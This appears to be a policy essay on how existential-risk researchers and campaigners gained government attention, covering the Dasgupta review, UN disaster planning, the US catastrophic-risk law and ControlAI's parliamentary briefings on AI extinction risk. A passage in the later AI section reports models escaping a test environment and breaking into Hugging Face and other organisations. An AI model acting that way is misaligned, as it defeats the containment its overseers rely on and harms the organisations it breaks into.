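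Its core is an inequality that compares what people take from nature with what nature can replace:

Ny/α > G(S)

N is the number of people, y is economic output per person, and α measures how efficiently the economy turns nature's goods into output. Ny/α is therefore humanity's total demand on the living world. S is the stock of nature, such as forests, soils and fish, and G(S) is how much of it regenerates in a year. The review estimates that sustaining current consumption would take 1.6 Earths, a figure the British security officials repeat. If output stayed the same, the economy would have to use nature 60% more efficiently to close that gap.

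Delay makes the problem worse. A fishing village that catches more fish than the stock can replace will have a smaller stock next year, and if the smaller stock breeds less, the same catch will do more damage. Dasgupta wanted governments to count such losses when they measured wealth, since a country's output can rise for years while its forests and fisheries run down. He also found that almost all governments were paying people more to exploit nature than to protect it.

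The review does discuss existential risk, at least in the edition that Cambridge University Press later published. The contents of *The Economics of Biodiversity* list a section called "The Repugnance of Existential Risks", about three pages long in a book of more than 600. It comes at the end of a chapter on what we owe to future generations, after a section on population ethics. The headings of the chapter on policy options cover reducing demand on nature, changing measures of economic progress and reforming institutions. A Treasury official who went straight to that chapter could easily miss the subject.

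Literary Hub's *The Repugnance of Human Extinction* describes the writer Jonathan Schell's claim that people alive today would find their own lives worth less if they learned that nobody would come after them. An artist, for example, would lose the future audience that gives her work some of its point. This reason for avoiding extinction doesn't depend on adding up the wellbeing of trillions of possible people, but it is still an ethical argument, and a finance ministry would have to work out for itself what to do about it.

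### What the review changed

In its July 2021 response, *The Economics of Biodiversity* (HM Treasury, 2021), the government agreed that economies depend on nature. It made general commitments to reverse the global loss of biodiversity by 2030 and to make economic and financial decisions support that goal. It also promised a legal target for the abundance of species in England by 2030 and a rule that new bilateral aid should do no harm to nature. Developers of major infrastructure would have to achieve "biodiversity net gain", which means leaving more habitat for wildlife than there was before the project.

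It is unclear how much of this was due to the review. Ministers already had an environment bill before Parliament and a 25-year plan for nature. Their listed responses to Dasgupta included plans for trees and peatland, paid for from a £640 million fund they had announced in the 2020 budget, before the review came out. Green Alliance (2021), an environmental think tank, welcomed the new species target and the net gain rule but said the response fell short of what was needed and included little new investment in nature.

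In an afterword in *The Economics of Biodiversity*, Dasgupta (2022) later sorted his ideas into three groups: those that decision makers had readily accepted and were putting into practice, those they accepted but thought unworkable for now, and those too politically sensitive for them even to acknowledge in public. So even a famous economist with a commission from the Treasury could not get decision makers to discuss parts of his subject publicly. Researchers who hope to use similar access to raise more unusual subjects will probably face at least as much difficulty.

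The Treasury still accepts the Dasgupta Review's main conclusion. In *Economics of Biodiversity Review*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, Reynolds (2025) said the government had updated its guidance on valuing nature when officials appraise spending. She also listed £5 billion over two years for farming and at least £400 million for trees and peatland. Such guidance can last a long time because officials use it on every large project, even when the minister in charge doesn't know of Dasgupta's work.

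Other gains look less secure. In May 2026 Alison Smith of Oxford's Leverhulme Centre for Nature Recovery gave evidence to a parliamentary inquiry that had asked, among other things, how far the government had carried out the review's recommendations. In *LCNR response*, Smith (2026) said ministers planned to exempt sites smaller than 0.2 hectares from net gain, which would be expected to halve the number of housing developments that provide it. She also said the official body that protects important wildlife sites had meant to create or extend 50 a year, but had averaged six since 2012 and almost stopped after 2023, which she blamed on budget cuts. The Office for Environmental Protection, the environmental watchdog, found in *Actions now will determine whether key 2030 environmental targets are met* that the government was largely on track for only three of 13 targets under the Environment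 Act.

A witness to a House of Commons committee contrasted Dasgupta's review with Nicholas Stern's earlier review of the economics of climate change, which had led to a Climate Change Act, carbon budgets and a permanent advisory committee. The witness thought the Treasury would act on such advice when its political leaders wanted it to, and saw more conflict in its handling of Dasgupta's review. Political will has evidently mattered more than the quality of the economics.

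### Whether it opened doors for existential risk researchers

The review's link to CSER was public. The opening slide of *The Economics of Biodiversity* (Dasgupta 2020), shown at a London School of Economics event in May 2020, named Dasgupta as chair of CSER's management board. If the trust argument is right, some officials who admired the review should later have been more willing to listen to his colleagues there.

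There is little sign of this in CSER's account of its influence. Its guide to policy work came out five months after the review, and none of the six successes it describes is the review or followed from it. The centre's summary of its influence for the national research assessment doesn't mention the review either. This may be because Dasgupta's work belonged to the economics faculty as much as to the centre. Rios Rojas and colleagues list the environment department and the United Nations biodiversity convention among the bodies CSER had worked with. The review could have led to either contact, but so could the centre's other projects. Environment officials, for example, had taken part in the Cambridge exercise on biological security.

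The people who clearly gained access were specialists in nature. Smith mentions that one of her Oxford colleagues has been working with the Treasury to carry out the recommendations. The security assessment cites the review for the figure of 1.6 Earths, not for anything about existential risk. So the review probably did some good in its own right, and it helped officials think about a possible catastrophe, but there is no clear case of it helping anyone get a hearing on AI or engineered pathogens. The security assessment studied worst cases of the kind Ó hÉigeartaigh had thought the review might pass to centres like his, but the government organised that work itself.

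### Naming catastrophe inside disaster planning

Disaster planners can talk about extreme events more openly, because preparing for bad outcomes is their job. Much of what they do would also help in a global catastrophe. A hospital with its own generator and water supply can keep working after a cyberattack, a solar storm or a war. But planning mostly reduces vulnerability and does little about the hazard itself. It would not stop an AI system from escaping human control, so anyone who accepts Ord's figures will think it does not reduce most of the risk.

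Ordinary plans also tend to assume that help will come from outside. A flooded county borrows pumps from its neighbours, and a country hit by an earthquake receives rescue teams from abroad. If an eruption dimmed the sun everywhere, no neighbour would have food to spare. Preparing for that would mean finding out which crops could grow in the cold and how to share the remaining food, and planners would learn only some of this from practising for floods. So it matters whether they explicitly consider the extreme case or just hope that ordinary preparation will cover it.

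The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction has addressed global catastrophic risk by name. Its work rests on the Sendai Framework, which governments adopted in 2015 and which runs until 2030. The framework covers rare, very large disasters as well as small, frequent ones, and includes both man-made and natural hazards, so existential risk researchers did not have to ask for a new mandate. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) counts the office among its partners. Thomas Cernev, then at CSER, wrote a background paper on global catastrophic risk and planetary boundaries for the office's main report of 2022. A year later, the office and the International Science Council published *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, whose subtitle includes the phrase "global and existential catastrophes". The report examines how familiar hazards might grow into disasters of that size.

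Governments have since accepted some of the language. In the Pact for the Future, which they adopted in September 2024, they said that humanity faced rising catastrophic and existential risks. They were more cautious about acting. The Secretary-General had proposed an emergency platform to bring governments and others together in a complex global shock, but the pact only asked him to consider ways of strengthening the response. The pact is also not legally binding. Its wording still stands in 2026, and an adviser can quote it to any government that signed up to it. But many people worked on the pact, including those behind the Secretary-General's earlier report, so the disaster office's researchers can claim only part of the credit.

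### The House of Lords and future generations

In December 2021 a British House of Lords committee chaired by Lord Arbuthnot published *Preparing for Extreme Risks*. One of its members was Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal and a co-founder of CSER. Rees already had a seat in the Lords and had written about threats to civilisation for years, so he did not need to work on a lesser issue to gain a hearing. The committee wanted an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience, led by a government chief risk officer, and wanted ministers to be far less secretive about the risks they were planning for. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience had already called for a chief risk officer that summer.

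The government adopted some of this in a weaker form. In its Resilience Framework of December 2022, it created a head of resilience inside the Cabinet Office and promised Parliament an annual statement on risk, but it did not set up the independent office. In August 2023 ministers published a much fuller National Risk Register, based on an assessment they had previously kept mostly secret. The Labour government that followed published a Resilience Action Plan in July 2025, along with a separate analysis of chronic risks, which wear a society down over years. Openness about risk has therefore survived a change of government better than many of the biodiversity measures have.

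The register still hides the difference in size between an ordinary disaster and a global one, as such grids often do. Its top level for deaths starts at just over 1,000 in Britain, and Covid-19 killed about two hundred times that many people. Adding one or two levels at the top would take almost no work and make the register more useful to people who worry about catastrophe.

The parliamentary group for future generations asked politicians to think further ahead. Rios Rojas and colleagues describe how its founders kept a database of members of Parliament and their interests, and adapted a standard letter to each one. This ordinary lobbying was enough to create the group and to help with Lord Bird's unsuccessful bill. The bill resembled a 2015 Welsh law, still in force, that requires public bodies to consider the long term and has a commissioner to oversee them.

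These groups have no formal powers. They dissolve at every general election, and members must register them again for them to continue. The group the Cambridge students founded therefore depended on finding willing members after July 2024, when hundreds of members of Parliament lost their seats or stood down. Some of its early supporters sat in the Lords and kept their places, which would have made this easier. But a post in the Cabinet Office or a line in Treasury guidance does not have to be re-established after an election.

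### The American law on global catastrophic risk

The United States went furthest in legislating on global catastrophic risk. In 2022 Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. The original bill would have set up a committee of agencies to oversee work on these risks. Congress instead gave that responsibility to the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), and passed the measure in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill.

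The Act defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction. It required the department to assess the risks of the next 30 years, including severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, sudden changes in climate and new technologies. The department had to report to Congress within a year and then every ten years. Officials also had to write a strategy for keeping civilians safe and supplied after a catastrophe, add it to existing federal disaster plans, and test it in an exercise. This is almost exactly what Baum means by mainstreaming, except that the law's purpose is explicit.

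Congress passed the Act without its supporters having to present extinction as a different issue. It probably helped that Covid-19 was recent, that the measure had a sponsor from each party and that it cost little. It was also part of a large bill that Congress passes every year, so few members would have had to defend it to their voters. The Act is good evidence that politicians can tolerate the subject, but weaker evidence that they care about it.

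RAND produced the assessment for the department in October 2024, about ten months late. Its researchers covered the six hazards in the Act, with AI as the new technology. They concluded that the overall risk had been growing and would probably keep growing over the next decade, mainly because of human activity. The risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes was not increasing. They were much less certain about AI, which could cause harm by itself or make the other hazards worse. They therefore treated it partly as a risk factor, like a food shortage, although most of the argument about AI is over whether it will directly cause a catastrophe.

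The Act is still useful in 2026 because it requires another assessment in the 2030s, whoever is president. The plans and exercises depend more on FEMA, which lost many experienced staff in 2025 as the Trump administration tried to move responsibility for disasters to the states. An executive order that March called for a national risk register, but only for risks to infrastructure. States can manage most floods and hurricanes with some federal money, but no state can plan by itself for a nuclear war or a year without a harvest, both of which the Act names. FEMA would have to prepare for those.

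## When to raise extreme risks from AI directly

In 2019, Ó hÉigeartaigh considered whether to press governments to put AI first. He commented under CSER's report that most people in the field would agree "it's not the time with transformative AI", meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. In November 2026, a British prime minister told Parliament that AI might escape human control. The evidence is patchy for crediting this either to the researchers who had gradually built up access or to the campaigners who had lost patience.

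### The reasons for waiting

Ó hÉigeartaigh argued mostly that the field was not ready. It still had to work out what to ask governments for, and it could build contacts and experience in the meantime.

CSER was already doing this. Its researchers advised Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the expert group drafting the European Union's ethics guidelines for AI, and the American bureau that runs export controls. With colleagues at Oxford, they also sent a United Nations panel a paper on governing AI, one of five that the panel highlighted from more than 150 submissions. CSER said its advice had helped influence the European guidelines, but it did not say what had changed.

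Waiting makes sense only if there will still be time to act later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an adviser has a 20% chance of persuading a government if she raises extinction now, and a 50% chance after five years of earning its trust. Let c be the chance that five years is too long, because someone has built a dangerous system by then or the government has already settled its rules. Her chance of success if she waits is:

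0.5 × (1 − c)

This is more than 20% as long as c is below 60%. Few experts in 2019 would have put c close to that. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) cites a 2016 survey of AI researchers whose combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would outdo human workers at every task within nine years, and 50% within 45. On those figures, waiting was a reasonable bet. It looks worse to anyone who now thinks such systems could arrive within a few years.

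The sum leaves out how one attempt affects the next. If an adviser talks about extinction too early, the official may never listen to them again, which makes waiting better than the sum suggests. But if officials need to hear a strange idea several times before they take it seriously, the five years spent not mentioning it are partly wasted.

### Joining present harms to distant ones

Some researchers tried to avoid the choice by working on near-term and long-term AI risks together. Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that it was a mistake to split the debate into near-term and long-term camps. Baum had proposed a similar reconciliation in 2018, adding that it was often worth emphasising near-term AI because officials and AI researchers were more interested in it. His advice was close to the indirect route, with AI's present harms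 as the mainstream issue.

Critch and Krueger thought the AI systems of 2020 were too limited to threaten humanity, but that solving those systems' problems could help with more capable ones. For example, a method that stops a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians might also help control a much more powerful machine. But if the method failed on that machine, it could give people a false sense of security. They listed 29 research directions, many of which people would probably pursue for other reasons, and called the overlap with ordinary safety and ethics "a feature, not a bug".

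In 2021, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to policy, using the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's term "incompletely theorised agreement". In such an agreement, people support the same policy even though they disagree about why it matters. For example, one campaigner may want outside auditors to inspect AI systems because she worries about racial bias, and another because he worries about extinction, but both can sign the same letter.

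Such an agreement may not survive the first hard decision. If the auditors can run only one set of tests, the two campaigners will want different ones. An official who heard only about bias would have no reason to protect the other set. The 2026 post *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* makes the general point that a recommendation is brittle when officials adopt it without the reasons behind it, because nobody can defend it once it becomes inconvenient.

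### What changed between 2023 and 2026

In spring 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the heads of the leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That November, the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Britain also set up an AI Safety Institute to test such models.

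In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This complicated the approach of linking present harms to distant ones. Researchers who had gained access to government through work on bias lost some of that access, while those who had worked on cybersecurity or biosecurity were better placed.

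Then AI systems caused some alarming incidents themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that its models had broken into three organisations, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*. In September the heads of both companies briefed the United Nations Security Council, and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

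The British debate has moved further since October. In November a House of Commons committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill and a new regulator with legal powers to pause high-risk training, delay or ban a model's release, and require independent checks of companies' safety claims. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told another committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He promised a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, and said he wanted the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in November 2027.

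The American government has been much less receptive. President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report, puts the budget of the American counterpart to Britain's institute at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget. So by late 2026 it was clearly time for advisers in London to talk about losing control of AI, but an adviser at the White House might still have done better to discuss other issues.

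### The argument for plain speech

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks advisers have been too timid. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he urges people to say what they believe about the dangers "loudly and often", especially if they work in policy. He argues that listeners pick up social cues, so an official will probably find extinction an embarrassing topic if his adviser seems embarrassed to mention it. He is more likely to take it seriously if she treats it as an obvious and serious threat.

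This differs from CSER's advice to fit the message to the official's view of the problem. It also implies that the field causes part of the stigma itself. If so, advisers could reduce it by changing their own manner, which is easier than changing a minister's opinions. But Soares's evidence is his own experience of such conversations, and others who follow the field doubt that many advisers hold back in this way.

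*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* gives examples of advisers who avoid naming extreme risks openly. Its author, who runs CeSIA, an AI safety think tank that works in France and with international bodies, says that almost all the think tanks whose members discuss existential risk freely in private obscure it in public. About ten organisations once wrote a joint submission to an international consultation without naming any specific risk. They intended it to gain them access, and feared that officials who disagreed about one risk would ignore the rest. CeSIA spent two weeks considering whether to sign, then sent its own submission. It had also removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional, which the author now regrets.

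According to the post, governments are failing to apply many useful safety measures they already know about, so talking more with the few hundred people who make and enforce policy will help more than further research. The author estimates that most of them have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. The United States has about 3.6 AI governance researchers for each advocate, and the author would prefer equal numbers, or even three advocates for each researcher.

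The author cites estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, to show what political will might achieve. Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world carried on roughly as it was, and 7% under a strong international agreement with a slowdown. He has since raised the second figure to about 19%. One forecaster's guesses are weak evidence, especially when one of them has nearly tripled, but they show how someone could expect an extra meeting to help more than an extra paper.

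CeSIA also searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI governance. "Cyber" appeared in 518, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. The last two counts understate concern about losing control of AI, because a writer can describe that risk without using either word. After a reader objected, the author accepted that about 7% of the submissions raised such concerns, though fewer than 1% mentioned extinction or anything as bad.

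The author acknowledges a stake in the answer, since CeSIA does the sort of work the post recommends. The author also concedes that international bodies may stop inviting people they regard as campaigners, and that people need not be as blunt as possible in a first meeting. The author proposes that some organisations work inside institutions while others speak from outside, which is fairly close to what Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted from purists and pragmatists in 2019.

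The post does cite one study that favours the indirect route. The 2025 study, by an organisation called Seismic, suggests that people may come to worry about AI through things they already care about, such as jobs or mental health. The author acknowledges that if this is right, much of the advocacy so far may have been wasted.

### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, has tested raising extreme risks directly more thoroughly than anyone else. Its staff brief politicians on the risk of extinction and ask them to sign a public statement. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea Miotti (2026) says that by March 2026 the group had briefed 279 lawmakers, mostly in Britain, Canada and Germany, and staff at more than 90 offices in the US Congress. He also says its work led to hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian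 Parliament.

The British campaign is the best documented. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, lgonza and a co-author count 125 signatories by May 2026, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About three staff held more than 160 meetings, and roughly half of the politicians they met who were not already supporters signed afterwards. Two debates in the House of Lords followed.

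*What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, by a ControlAI adviser, reports that members of Parliament and their staff, when first shown the group's statement, predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By February 2026 more than 100 had signed the statement. This is the best evidence for Soares's argument, because people who knew Parliament well had overestimated the stigma. The experts who told the Johns Hopkins researchers that officials would roll their eyes at talk of catastrophe may have made the same mistake.

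However, the statement is milder than the campaign. Its first sentence reports only that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and the heads of AI companies "have stated" that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, which a politician can accept without agreeing with them. The rest says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and calls for the binding regulation that the government had already promised. A member of Parliament who thought extinction very unlikely could sign it without much discomfort, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of how many politicians believe in the risk.

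Politicians who agree to a meeting are also probably more interested than those who ignore the email. This may explain why half of those who met signed, when research on persuasion would suggest a much smaller effect. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites experiments in which a ten-minute doorstep conversation changed attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, and concludes that one meeting with a minister's aide will achieve almost nothing. Perhaps ControlAI found people who were already close to agreeing and gave them a reason to say so publicly. That would still be useful, but such people will become harder to find.

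lgonza and the co-author compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and conclude that it was among the fastest. They disclose that they belong to a group that some of ControlAI's staff founded, and that ControlAI commented on their draft. They also chose the campaigns and rated how hard each one's request was.

Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature law, is the comparison they consider closest. It won over 246 members of the two Houses in about five and a half years, or 45 a year. ControlAI's 125 signatories in 16 months come to 94 a year. But that figure includes the devolved legislatures, and it counts from December 2024, whereas the adviser says the briefings began that September. Counting only Westminster, and starting in September, gives:

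93 ÷ 20 months × 12 ≈ 56 a year

This is still about a quarter faster than Zero Hour, though not twice as fast, and for a much less familiar cause. ControlAI compares less well with Friends of the Earth, whose Big Ask campaign had at least 120 staff and a public that had already heard of climate change. That campaign ended with the Climate Change Act of 2008, while ControlAI has not yet changed any law.

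ControlAI has drafted a bill to ban superintelligence, which Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament who supports the campaign, introduced on 8 September 2026. Three days later more than 70 members of the two Houses, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, asked Burnham to support it, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Its second reading was due on 13 November, but it was unlikely to progress without the government's support, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Ben Lake, another signatory, was due to lead the first Commons debate on the subject, according to Davies (2026) in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*.

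According to *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti!*, an article on the Turkish news site Mynet, ControlAI also advised on an American bill. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced versions of it in September. The bill would ban superintelligence and pause the training of other advanced systems until a new federal department writes safety rules. Both versions went to committee, and Mynet expects neither the American nor the British bill to become law.

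The Hugging Face attack in July probably helped these bills, but more than 100 politicians had already signed ControlAI's statement by February. ControlAI can therefore reasonably claim to have found support before the events that made its argument easier to make. But its statement relies on warnings from Nobel laureates and company heads, and a campaigner in 2019 would have had very few such names to cite.

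### Entering through cyberattacks and biological weapons

The alternative is to begin with the misuse of AI, since governments already have agencies and budgets for countering cyberattacks and biological weapons. An adviser can show a security official how quickly AI systems are getting better at breaking into networks, then explain that people may struggle to control a system with those skills.

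Something like this happened in November. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* says the prime minister based his comments on research by the AI Security Institute, which had found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete by itself was doubling every eight months, and later in under five. That suggests a routine security measurement led him to talk about losing control of AI. But the institute's letter to him also relied on a different trend, companies' growing use of AI to build their next models, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. That trend could have alarmed officials who had no interest in hacking.

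CeSIA's experience was less encouraging. The think tank's meetings with ministers' advisers became easier when Anthropic's Mythos model drew attention to AI's hacking skills, but *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports that "people stopped there" and did not go on to loss of control. The post describes a similar result at the last G7 meeting, where the ministers' declaration mentioned cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but not loss of control, and the main priority on AI was child safety.

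Burnham's announcement gives this complaint some support. The cyber measures in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* include a bill requiring organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours, a review of every department's defences, and an action plan due on 9 December. The main response to losing control of AI is an international agreement that nobody has negotiated yet. Some of the £500 million he mentioned is for testing the most advanced models, which could help with both dangers. But although the speech was about losing control of AI, he was much more specific about cyber attacks, which his officials already knew how to handle.

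Cyberattacks may not have displaced the larger risk. A government can pass a cyber bill more quickly than it can negotiate a treaty, and an attack had just forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. Whether the cabinet committee still discusses loss of control after the department's systems are working again will be a better test than Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on the public.

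Even the direct campaign uses familiar issues. ControlAI's statement describes superintelligence as a threat to national security, and its bill defines superintelligence by the damage it could do to the security of the United Kingdom. In March 2026 Sobel and ten other members of Parliament tried to amend a cyber security bill so that ministers could order the shutdown of AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI, which had helped to draft the amendment, named the extreme risk openly but attached it to a bill the government already wanted, much as the defenders of dry land attached their cause to climate change. This approach may invite the problems of securitisation, but it avoids the charge that ControlAI is hiding its aims.

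The Commons committee that wanted a new regulator used an economic argument. In its report, *Guardrails for Growth*, it argued that safeguards would give businesses the confidence to use AI and let Britain sell its expertise in testing, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. It also wanted rules to apply while companies were still developing a system, which matters a great deal if the danger is that AI escapes during training or testing. These powers are stronger than those specified in ControlAI's first statement, and the committee justified them largely by benefits unrelated to extinction.

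### Who was consulted when the window opened

If early access works, a government is likely to consult the people who built it when what Kingdon calls a policy window opens. 10 Downing Street named those Burnham had consulted in late November: the AI Security Institute, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He also planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. The announcement did not mention CSER, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience or ControlAI, although any of them could have influenced the officials who briefed him.

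The institute's case comes closest to supporting the indirect route. Ministers had relied on the institute for three years to test AI models. When its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, he repeated the sentence to Parliament almost at once, including their caveat that they were highly uncertain. The support is limited because the government had set up the institute partly to study such risks, so its officials did not first have to earn a hearing on another subject. Still, the case suggests that a government will listen to a warning about extreme risks from people whose routine work it already uses.

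Amodei had also worked on ordinary AI safety long before he ran a company. He was the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Critch and Krueger cite as work relevant to both small and existential dangers. But Burnham probably called him because he runs Anthropic. Running an AI company gives someone information that ministers need and regular access to them. lgonza and their co-author found at least 530 meetings between British ministers and the AI industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. Google and DeepMind met ministers at the technology department 37 times, more than all non-industry participants combined.

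Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, has documented links to both routes. In 2019 he was due to spend about a day a week at CSER and was involved in its biosecurity work, and he later signed ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*. He may have learned at CSER to take extreme risks from AI seriously. But he was already vice chair of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, so he had been thinking about catastrophe before he arrived. ControlAI might have persuaded him even if he had never worked with CSER.

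The two routes can work in sequence, as they did for David Krueger. In 2020 he and Critch wrote about research that could help with both ordinary AI safety and human survival. He later testified at the Canadian hearings that Miotti credits to ControlAI. A campaigner who had never published on AI could have prompted the hearings, but the committee would still have needed someone like Krueger to answer its questions.

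Another possible case is Darren Jones, who wrote the foreword to the government's biological security report in July 2026. That autumn he published an open letter calling for the United Nations to step in over the unsafe development of superintelligence. This fits the trust argument, since he had already dealt with another extreme risk. But nothing on record shows that a biosecurity adviser persuaded him, and by then the attack on Hugging Face had made AI risk hard for any politician to miss.

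The larger claims have the same problem. ControlAI briefed the prime minister's office before May, but Burnham took over in July and may have brought in different advisers. The Straits Times quotes him as saying it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown as an issue since then. In those months he had seen the company incidents, a letter from more than 70 members of Parliament and peers, and an attack on one of his departments. Any of these may have led him to act. The briefing papers his officials wrote that autumn would show whose arguments they used, but the government has published only the institute's letter.
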